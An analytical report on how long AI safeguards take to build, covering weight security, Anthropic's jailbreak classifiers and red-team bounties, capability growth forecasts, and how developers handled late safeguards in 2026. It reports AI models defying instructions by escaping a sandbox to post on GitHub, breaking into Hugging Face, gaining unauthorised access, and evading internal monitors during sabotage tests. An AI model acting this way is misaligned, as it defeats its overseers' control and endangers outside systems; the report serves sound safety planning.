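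| Staff vetting | A legal basis for screening and monitoring | No figure in the draft | Can start with present staff |
| Secure supply chain | An inventory and new contract terms | No figure in the draft | Inspection possible; some replacement likely |

Builders can work on the rooms while a manufacturer designs the chips and investigators vet the staff. But installing the chips and testing the complete system have to come last, so a delay in either the rooms or the chips delays completion.

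### Learning to work differently

At SL5, a researcher could no longer try out code on a model's weights line by line, because every piece of code would need testing and a signature before it entered the enclave. The Red Zone would have no wireless devices or video calls, and important actions involving the weights would need a second person's approval. According to RAND, even SL4 would require a developer to give up more productivity and convenience than SL3. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and convenience the most.

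Thiergart warned against simply copying government practice. She argued that dividing information as strictly as most secret programmes do would make research too slow to compete, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft therefore lets AI systems and researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves.

How long an organisation needs to adjust is hard to estimate. Thiergart and colleagues include organisational capability among the things to plan years in advance. Anthropic says many of its goals require different departments to coordinate, and it publishes dates partly to make that happen. Staff can practise before the building is ready. Anthropic, for example, has begun running normal workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. A developer that waited until construction was finished to start practising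 would have to add the adjustment period to its lead time.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Roadmap allows some comparison between planned and actual dates. Its goals are part of the company's own plans, which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. Anthropic distinguishes these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Previous goals* (2026) archives earlier versions of the goals.

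| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| List the components needed for extremely secure working, with a first estimate of costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with a prototype but little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that verifies which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Finished and running on live traffic |
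| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to check them | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Under way, with two areas added |

The inventory of secure components is the most relevant to lead times. On 2 April, Anthropic gave itself six weeks to complete it. On 5 May, it postponed the deadline to the end of September, which made the planned duration about four times as long. It did so because it moved people to the broader list of improvements, which it expected to do more for safety in the short term. A developer estimating its own lead time should allow for this kind of delay, since the same security engineers often have to work on both urgent and slow projects.

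Anthropic built working prototypes, which this phase did not strictly require, and began putting the necessary controls into use. It also investigated which systems would take longest to adapt for work in isolation. But it set aside the physical security controls it had planned to include in the simulation, and its October update gives no costs or durations. Buildings are likely to be among the slowest parts of SL5, so the work leaves out some of the information that other developers most need.

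The July 2027 goal is harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) had set that date by 5 May, so it was allowing at least 14 months for a broad improvement in security that it did not link to any of RAND's levels. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its models run on, because it was building more of its own data centres. It kept the same date. It makes sense to add physical security during construction, when it is cheapest. The goal requires only "a strong majority" of the improvements, so Anthropic could meet it with some of the slowest unfinished. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version.

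### Which level is enough

The lead time a developer needs depends on how much security it needs. RAND's experts differed only over details of SL3, such as whether to add or remove a few measures, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5 in ways that greatly affect the lead time. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker. If they are right, a developer can do without the shielded buildings and special chips, and its lead time may be a year or two. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states, in which case no amount of notice is enough and the developer has to consider whether to create the weights at all.

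Past attacks make the optimistic view hard to accept. RAND lists successful break-ins at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. It warns that the known cases understate the danger, because most of the advanced operations its government experts knew of had never become public. So a developer that hasn't detected any thefts can't conclude that SL3 is working.

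The pessimistic view probably goes too far as well. Jeffrey thought that leading states could break into almost any target, but only at such expense that they have to choose their targets. Each time they use an unknown software flaw, they risk exposing it and may have to spend millions of dollars to find another. Imperfect security can therefore be worthwhile if it makes theft slower and more expensive, although it will help least with the models that states are keenest to steal.

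The experts also disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A developer could reduce the number much sooner than it could finish a new building, and RAND thought that better software for using the weights would make this less disruptive. The experts agreed much more on the need for modern, well-run basic security, which a developer can begin to improve without deciding between SL3 and SL5.

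Testing adds to the lead time at the higher levels. Companies normally hire specialists to try to break into their systems, but Jeffrey argued that even the best specialists are far less capable than leading states. States can also do things that hired testers legally can't, such as placing spies among the staff or sabotaging a supplier. He concluded that developers would need government experts to find out whether SL5 worked. A developer might therefore have the building, chips and trained staff in place and still have to wait for a government to test its security.

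## How long it takes to build deployment protections

Protections against misuse take months to build, compared with years for the strongest weight security. Anthropic deployed classifiers against biological weapons within three months of deciding to, although it had started developing the method well before that. By December of the same year, it was testing a redesigned version, so the lead time recurs.

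### From written rules to a classifier

A developer begins by deciding what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic staff do this by writing a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless questions.

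To write such a list for weapons, the developer has to know which kinds of help would make a difference. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic consulted outside specialists and concluded that an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Extracting a single fact would leave most of the work undone, so Anthropic concentrated on stopping *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompting techniques that defeat a model's protections on most questions in a field.

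Next, a language model that doesn't refuse requests writes example questions and answers for each category. Other software translates, rephrases and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks. Engineers add harmless material and train a classifier on all of it. In Anthropic's first system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the second classifier could cut the answer off partway.

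Training a classifier is quick once the data exist. In May 2025, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train an updated classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, although deploying it could take days longer. Most of the lead time probably goes into making the classifier strict enough to stop attackers without refusing other users, and then finding out whether it works.

### Testing the classifier on attackers and ordinary users

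Anthropic's prototype was robust but impractical. Over two months, 183 active outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The next version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. It also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

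People can adapt in ways that a fixed set of attacks can't, so Anthropic also put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to break it. No one broke it in the first five days, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

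A real attacker would probably need more than 50 hours, because the demo told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, 50 hours is little more than a working week for one skilled person.

Outside testers also find faults in the software around a classifier. One report from the two-month programme looked like a universal jailbreak until staff traced it to a bug that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its answer. A developer therefore needs time to test the finished product as well as the classifier.

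### Lead times from the published dates

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below Anthropic's weapons threshold that it needed no new protections, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not it proved necessary, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025). Claude Opus 4 came out in May with the protections in place, so the work after the decision took at most three months.

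Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the protections when it released the model. It noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold. Anthropic applied the protections before finishing the evaluation, so the wait for a decision did not add to its lead time.

Three months is roughly Anthropic's *activation time*, the part of the lead time that remains once everything that can be prepared in advance is ready. The full lead time was longer. The two-month test of the prototype was over by the end of January 2025, so it began by the end of November, at least six months, give or take a week, before the release of Opus 4. This is a lower bound because it leaves out the research and the building of the prototype. But Anthropic had no model that called for the protections before May, so a developer in a hurry might have moved faster.

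OpenAI's dates are less informative. On 18 June 2025, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent with protections for that level. But by June OpenAI had already added early versions of these protections to o3 and other models below High, so the month between the two dates is a very weak lower bound on how long they took to build.

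Starting early helped OpenAI use what it learned from the weaker models to improve its filters and fix problems in its human review process. A dangerous request that slipped through at that stage would have reached a model that OpenAI considered unable to help much with it.

The developer in the hacking example allowed three months for its classifiers. That looks reasonable if the developer already has a working method, but it should probably allow at least twice as long if it has to develop one. Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology, because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

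### Account checks and human reviewers

Some legitimate users need answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic exempts such customers from some of its filters after manually checking that they are genuine organisations, have basic security and have followed its rules. It then monitors how they use the model. In June 2025, OpenAI already had early versions of its filters running but was still working out how to give vetted institutions fuller access. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a later OpenAI programme that gives trusted developers access to a specialised biology model.

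A developer also needs people to deal with whatever the filters miss. OpenAI's filters can trigger an automated review and then a human one, and staff may then suspend the account or, in extreme cases, notify the police. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative spoke of needing "near perfection" and said that when automated detection missed something, human reviewers had to catch it in time to prevent harm.

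Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers on past conversations, pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how long such arrangements took to set up. A developer can work on them while it trains its classifiers, but it has to recruit reviewers who know the subject. OpenAI found that most expert testers lacked knowledge of biological risks, while most biologists had little experience attacking models, so it paired the two groups for the most sophisticated tests.

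### Why a working protection needs rebuilding

After the first classifiers, further tests showed that attackers could make a question and its answer each look harmless when read separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half, so they added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple calculation based on the guarded model's internal activity. OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages, starting with a fast classifier that determines whether the conversation is about biology.

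Anthropic began a month-long trial of the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic on 1 December 2025, just over six months after releasing Opus 4. That gap is at best a rough guide to how long a redesign takes, because Anthropic had already begun improving its classifiers by May 2025 and doesn't say when it started on the new design.

The redesigned protection requires much less extra computation, about 1%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the trial's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues put the previous generation's rate at 0.073% in their own comparison, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the redesign.

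The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, they would have found about four in the newer test, but even if the new system is no better, there is roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

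Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a fundamentally new attack may require weeks or months of work on new defences. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, which reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The training also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so developers have to check how each update affects legitimate users.

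More capable models can also make old protections inadequate. Getting past a classifier often makes the model's answers worse. One attack reduced Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. If a much stronger model lost a similar share of its ability, it might still be as useful to an attacker as Opus 4 working normally. A classifier could therefore protect less even if it were as hard to defeat as before.

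Anthropic also accepted some gaps in its protection. In 2025 it expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered this tolerable largely because someone would need weeks or months of help to build a weapon. The hacking developer could not rely on that argument if its model could complete an attack in an afternoon.

Much of the work carries over to the next model, but the testing mostly doesn't.

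| Step | Time, where known | For the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to block | Not stated | Reuse for the same danger; write new rules for another |
| Create training and test data | Not stated | Reuse, and add new attacks |
| Train the classifier | 30 to 40 minutes for an update | A separate classifier can carry over; a probe needs retraining because it reads one model's internal activity |
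| Measure false refusals and cost | One month in the 2025–26 trial | Repeat |
| Attack with outside testers | Two months in the first programme | Repeat |
| Repair | 1 to 10 days, or weeks to months for new defences | Keep earlier repairs; continue as new attacks appear |
| Account checks and incident response | Not stated | Reuse, with staff for new dangers |

Anthropic reviews its safeguards before it releases a substantially different model, puts an existing model into a new product, or lets customers fine-tune an existing model. A developer may therefore have to repeat some of these steps even when it has no new model.

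### Protections for internal use

In 2026 OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model it had trained to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case, staff told the model to post its benchmark results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub.

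OpenAI paused access. Its existing controls checked one action at a time, but the model had combined steps that each looked acceptable into something nobody would have approved. Staff therefore built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. They also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer.

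Staff tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI does not say when the pause began. On 20 July, it wrote that it had announced the model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture about two months before, and that access had resumed "several weeks ago". The repair took at most about six weeks if the pause began after that announcement, but could have taken longer if it began earlier.

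Either way, the result was a first version for a limited group of staff, which OpenAI was still tuning to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A developer that wants to give all its staff and agents access to such a model should probably allow more time. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since access resumed, but that covered only a few weeks of limited use. In the same month, its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Internal protections may therefore have to be ready before a model is finished, which leaves less time to build them than to build protections that only customers need.

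### Why weight security has to be ready too

Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 depended on both its classifiers and its security measures. The classifiers made misuse through Anthropic's own products harder, but would not have stopped misuse by anyone who stole the weights. Anthropic judged such a theft unlikely because of its security measures, which included limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that a second person must approve sensitive actions. These measures were meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states.

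Theft would also make the later repairs useless, because Anthropic cannot install a new classifier on a stolen copy.

A developer can start building classifiers much later than a secure data centre, but it must finish both by the time the model reaches the danger threshold. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 safeguards when it published its first policy in September 2023, and it activated them 20 months later. Some of that time may have been slack, since no model had needed the safeguards sooner. But the 20 months are a better guide to how long the whole job takes than the three months between Anthropic's decision and the release of Opus 4. The resulting security covered only non-state attackers.

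## Lead times set against capability growth

Misuse classifiers may take six months to build, and a secure data centre three to five years. At recent rates, three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the best models of late 2026. If those late-2026 models were at the danger threshold, developers would have needed the warning to start building the data centre when models were at about GPT-4's level.

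### Growth while the work goes on

The table below uses three lead times. Six months is roughly how long a first set of classifiers takes, 36 months was the SL5 Task Force's original goal for SL5, and 60 months is the weakly supported figure that Jeffrey attributed to RAND.

For growth, it uses METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, seven months and 89 days, as well as four months, which is close to most recent estimates. It also includes a slower rate for hacking. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The firm found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

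| Measure | Rate of growth | In 6 months | In 36 months | In 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubles every 89 days | 4x | 5,000x | 1.5 million x |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 4 months | 2.8x | 512x | 33,000x |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | 1.8x | 35x | 380x |
| Hacking horizon | Doubles every 9.8 months | 1.5x | 13x | 70x |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gains 14 to 15 points a year | 7 points | 43 points | 73 points |

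Because time horizons grow exponentially, a lead time six times as long needs far more than six times the margin. Disagreement about the growth rate also matters more over longer lead times. Over six months, the fastest METR estimate gives a little over twice as much growth as the slowest, but over 60 months it gives about 4,000 times as much. A developer can therefore plan classifiers with a poor estimate of the doubling time, but needs a better one to plan a data centre.

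Gains on Epoch's index add up instead of multiplying, so growth over long periods is easier to picture. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are 41 points apart, and the industry took three and a half years to gain those points. At the present rate, it would gain slightly more than that in three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the index rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. Even at that pace, it would rise 40 points in five years, so a developer that began a five-year safeguards project when GPT-4 was its best model would have been building safeguards for a model about as capable as Astra.

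### A danger threshold of 160 hours

The developer in the hacking example might set its danger threshold at attacks that would take a specialist 160 hours, or four working weeks. As before, it tests every three months and needs a month to decide, and it expects capability to double every four months.

If the safeguard takes 12 months to build, the developer needs 4 + 12 = 16 months' notice, or four doublings, so the warning threshold is 160 ÷ 16 = 10 hours. If it takes 36 months, the developer needs 40 months' notice, or ten doublings, and the threshold is 160 ÷ 1,024 hours, about 9 minutes. For a 60-month safeguard, the threshold is about 9 seconds.

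Ten hours is a workable warning threshold because a model that can carry out a ten-hour attack is already doing a smaller version of what the developer fears, and testers can observe this. The measurement is still rough, however. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, just above the threshold, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists several reasonable changes to the method that would have put the estimate below ten hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. A correction for noise in the human timings, which METR considers very uncertain, lowered it to 7 hours 38 minutes.

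The estimate would have fallen to 9 hours if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Without failures on easy tasks, METR's fitted curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. A slightly better model could therefore have scored below the warning threshold.

The range from 7 to 12 hours amounts to about three months of growth, which a developer with a 16-month plan can cover by adding a reserve. METR's error margins are often a factor of two in each direction, so allowing for one extra doubling would lower the warning threshold from 10 hours to 5.

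No such adjustment makes the 9-minute warning usable, because the warning for a three-year safeguard fell in 2024, when the best models could do coding jobs of a few minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares two versions of METR's testing software on its original tasks and estimates GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 with the other. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and by that December OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes.

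A developer that noticed the crossing would have learned very little about attacks on a bank, because short tasks can't show whether a model will stick to a plan for weeks or get past people trying to stop it. The developer would also have had to guess when ten more doublings would be complete. They would take about 29 months at 89 days each, or 70 months at seven months each, so the danger could arrive anytime from late 2026 to 2030. From the 10-hour warning, four doublings remain, which would take between 12 and 28 months at the same two rates.

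If a safeguard takes months to build, a developer can wait for a test result and still finish on time, as long as its warning margin allows for the lead time. A test result is almost no help with safeguards that take years, so the developer has to decide from a forecast. London's flood planners do the same, but AI developers have a much less reliable trend to work from.

By November 2026, models could reportedly complete tasks that take about a working week. If that means 40 hours, two doublings remained before 160 hours, which would take eight months at the recent rate. After four months of testing and deciding, the developer would have four months left to build the safeguards.

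### Starting the clock in May 2024

In its May 2024 report on model weights, RAND wrote that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investments "starting today". A developer that began work on SL5 that month would finish in May 2029, if the five-year figure is right.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. That was 27 months after RAND's report, so the five-year project would have had 33 months to go, and a three-year project would have had nine. A developer that could build SL5 in two years would have finished three months before the announcement.

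There is no sign that any developer began in 2024. A year after the report, Thiergart thought most companies were just finishing SL2. A year later, the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues was at its first revision.

The comparison assumes that a model with Critical hacking ability needs SL5, but developers don't agree that it does. Google recommends little more than SL2 for models that greatly assist cyberattacks. A developer that considered SL3 enough might have needed only a year or two to reach it and could have finished before Astra.

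Astra's label is also open to dispute. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a hardened browser. It found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web page. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

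The two findings may reflect different ideas of what counts as hardened. If Irregular's finding is the better guide and the real crossing comes a year later, in September 2027, a three-year project begun in May 2024 would have finished a few months before it. The five-year project would have finished 21 months too late.

A 12-month safeguard does much better in the same kind of test. Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index. At 14.5 points a year, the 16 months of notice correspond to about 19 points, which puts the warning threshold just under 148. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025, slightly below the threshold, and GPT-5 passed it in August with 150. The developer would then have had almost 13 months before OpenAI named Astra, enough for a month of deciding and nearly 12 of building.

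The close fit is partly luck. The 90% interval around o3-pro's score runs from 146 to 151, so the model could easily have set off the warning two months sooner. More importantly, nobody in 2025 knew that Critical hacking ability would arrive at a score of 167. A 12-month margin was large enough in this exercise, but a developer would still have needed to place the danger threshold correctly. The warning for a 36-month safeguard would have been at 119, and GPT-4 was already well above that when it was released.

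OpenAI also had a warning in February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra reached Critical about seven months later. That is enough time to retrain classifiers that already work, but less than the eight months the hacking developer needs to rebuild its weight storage.

### Extending the trend

Forecasts that extend exponential curves for years have a bad record, and the researchers who measure AI progress warn against extending theirs. METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most work that takes people months requires collaboration, which METR's tasks leave out. It is also unclear whether a three-year horizon would describe a model that works alone or one that gets regular feedback from a manager. AISI likewise describes the curve it fits to hacking results as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

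This scepticism is warranted for the largest figures in the table. Growth of 33,000x from 40 hours would mean models could do tasks that take 1.3 million hours, or about 650 years of one person's work. Nobody has a test for tasks that long or a clear idea of what one would be.

Growth may slow, as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted, but it is hard to tell from METR's data when that would happen. METR explains that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

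Growth may also speed up. METR thinks there is a good argument that human-level AI would have an unlimited time horizon. If so, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially, but nobody knows how much faster. In one forecasting model, by AI Futures, changing only the assumption about this speedup moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

Even short-range forecasts of capability growth are imprecise. Epoch AI fitted its trend to models released up to June 2026. For a record-setting model in January 2027, the 90% prediction interval runs from 166 to 176, a range equal to more than eight months of growth.

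All of this weakens the case for starting early much less than it weakens the case for using the formula to predict the year in which a model will be dangerous. A developer whose best model is at 40 hours, with a danger threshold at 160, only has to ask whether two more doublings will take longer than building the safeguard, and can do so without assuming 33,000x growth. If it starts a 36-month safeguard at once, the safeguard will be ready in time only if capability doubles no faster than every 18 months, which is almost twice the longest doubling time in the table. A five-year safeguard would need a doubling time of at least 30 months.

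The 160-hour example can be recalculated at slower rates, again with four months for testing and deciding.

| Lead time | Warning if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 hours | 59 hours | 79 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 33 hours | 52 hours |
| 36 months | 9 minutes | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| 60 months | 9 seconds | 17 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |

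With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the warning for a three-year safeguard comes at a time horizon of three hours instead of nine minutes, and tests are far more informative at that length. The developer would have seen the warning go off in 2025, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November.

For short lead times, whether the developer still has time depends on how fast capability grows. With models at 40 hours, the developer has missed the 12-month warning if the doubling time is four or seven months, but not if it is 9.8 months. The six-month warning is still ahead if the doubling time is seven or 9.8 months.

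Models had passed the warnings for the 36-month and 60-month safeguards by the end of 2026, whichever column is right. This conclusion depends on the danger threshold as well as the growth rate. At a doubling time of four months, a developer could still be waiting for the 36-month warning only if its danger threshold were above 41,000 hours, or some 20 years of one person's work. At 9.8 months, a threshold above about 680 hours would be enough. Someone who expects slow growth and also thinks that only a model capable of year-long projects is dangerous can therefore reasonably reject the conclusion, but holding just one of those views is not always enough.

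The doubling rate matters most for long-range plans. METR extended its long-run trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A developer that accepted this forecast in 2024 could have begun a five-year project and expected to finish in time. If the horizon doubles every four months, models reach 167 hours in mid-2027, before that project would be finished.

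### Long tasks and dangerous ones

A model's time horizon does not by itself determine whether it is dangerous. METR found that horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If a danger threshold depends on that skill, and the skill improves as fast as programming does, models will reach the threshold about two years later than their horizons on software tasks suggest.

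This changes the date of the crossing but doesn't reduce the margin, because the growth figures in the table depend only on how fast an ability improves. If computer use doubled every four months and the safeguard took 36 months, a developer that measured the ability directly would still need its warning at 1/1,024 of the danger threshold, but would have more time before the warning went off.

For hacking, the mismatch may make every warning in the example too late. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, had a horizon of roughly three hours on its tasks, with a budget of two million tokens. If hacking horizons had kept doubling every 5.7 months, the best models would have reached about seven hours by September, when OpenAI judged Astra to be at the Critical level. Astra may well have been ahead of that trend. Even so, the 160 hours in the example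 could be many times too high for a threshold like OpenAI's.

Some dangers also arise only when a model is more reliable than current tests can measure. For example, a company would be unlikely to hand its research over to a model that failed at half of its tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole set had only 228 in early 2026. A developer whose threshold requires that much reliability therefore can't place it on the horizon scale.

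The comparison with RAND's report avoids these problems because it involves no horizon. It needs only the date of a proposal, an estimate of how long the work would take, and the date OpenAI concluded from actual exploits that a model was dangerous.

### If AI speeds up the security work

The formula holds the lead time fixed while models improve, although the same models could help engineers find flaws, write secure software and check suppliers. If AI tripled the speed of security work and capability growth stayed the same, a 36-month safeguard would take 12 months, and its warning threshold would rise from 9 minutes to 10 hours.

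But AI good enough to do this would probably speed up AI research too. Suppose it doubles the pace of both. The safeguard then takes 18 months to build, and capability doubles every two months. Testing and deciding still take four months, so the developer needs 22 months' notice, or 11 doublings, one more than before. The warning threshold falls to under 5 minutes. To gain anything, the developer needs AI to help its security engineers considerably more than it helps its researchers.

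Some of the work, such as building shielded rooms, making chips and vetting staff, is also hard to speed up. If half of the 36 months went into tasks like these, the safeguard would take at least 18 months however good the software became. Even if capability still doubled only every four months, the warning would then be at three and a half hours, a level that Claude Opus 4.5 passed in November 2025.

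## What happens when safeguards are late

A developer whose model reaches the danger threshold before the safeguards are finished can stop developing the model, restrict who uses it, or continue with the safeguards already in place. AI companies did all three in 2026. Stopping comes closest to making up for a missed warning because it gives engineers time to finish the safeguards while the model gets no stronger.

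### From High to Critical in seven months

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, 183 days later, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September, 208 days after the February release. It released Astra broadly on 3 September, with limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

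These are the dates of OpenAI's decisions, and the models may have crossed the thresholds at other times. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the February model as High, so its models may not have reached that level until later. Astra may already have been Critical before the August tests. Either would make the true interval shorter than seven months. The interval would be longer if Irregular was right that Astra could not yet defeat fully hardened targets.

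The 27 days from 7 August to 3 September show what a developer can finish once it has a possibly Critical model on its servers.

### What OpenAI finished in time

OpenAI says that by August it had strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with every launch since February. For Astra, it concentrated on training the model itself to refuse forbidden requests. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky. It added a monitor to customers' sessions, similar to the one it used internally, that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised.

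OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, restricted their network access and encrypted stored copies of the model. A company can do all of this on machines it already has. OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't mention shielded rooms, purpose-built chips or a target on RAND's scale. In the 27 days, OpenAI finished deployment protections it had been developing for months and added some of the faster weight-security measures, but this isn't evidence that a developer can speed up the slower ones.

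Some work was unfinished on 1 September. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs, and a new round of attacks on the safeguards was under way. OpenAI expected the monitors to interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

Monitoring had also become less dependable as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI considered the release safe partly because Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from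 the developer's own test, and OpenAI's safety judgment depends on it more than it would if the monitors were harder to evade.

### Restricting the model

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It planned to give network defenders access later. Until then, most defenders could not use those abilities to find flaws in their own systems, so the late safeguard also held back the people OpenAI most wanted to help.

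A developer that restricts a model also loses sales and some of its lead. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The people who keep access often get the least protected version, because testers need a model that doesn't refuse and some trusted partners need one for defensive work. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models running without cyber safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests, and the UK's AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test of its own in August. Restricting a model to a few expert users reduces the number of possible attackers, but it does little to stop the model from exceeding its instructions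 and nothing to protect the weights.

### Carrying on with weaker protection

At first, the developer loses the least by continuing as before, because researchers keep working, customers keep paying and no competitor catches up. But it accepts that its defences may fail against a model they were not designed for, and it may not notice immediately if they do.

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their main training runs. It did not monitor every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, the company did not find out until a week later. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they estimated the computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

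OpenAI has since concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, it already had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it where the danger arose, and more time to build safeguards would not have fixed that. Already having the safeguard may also explain why OpenAI could resume much of its work within weeks.

### The halts of 2026

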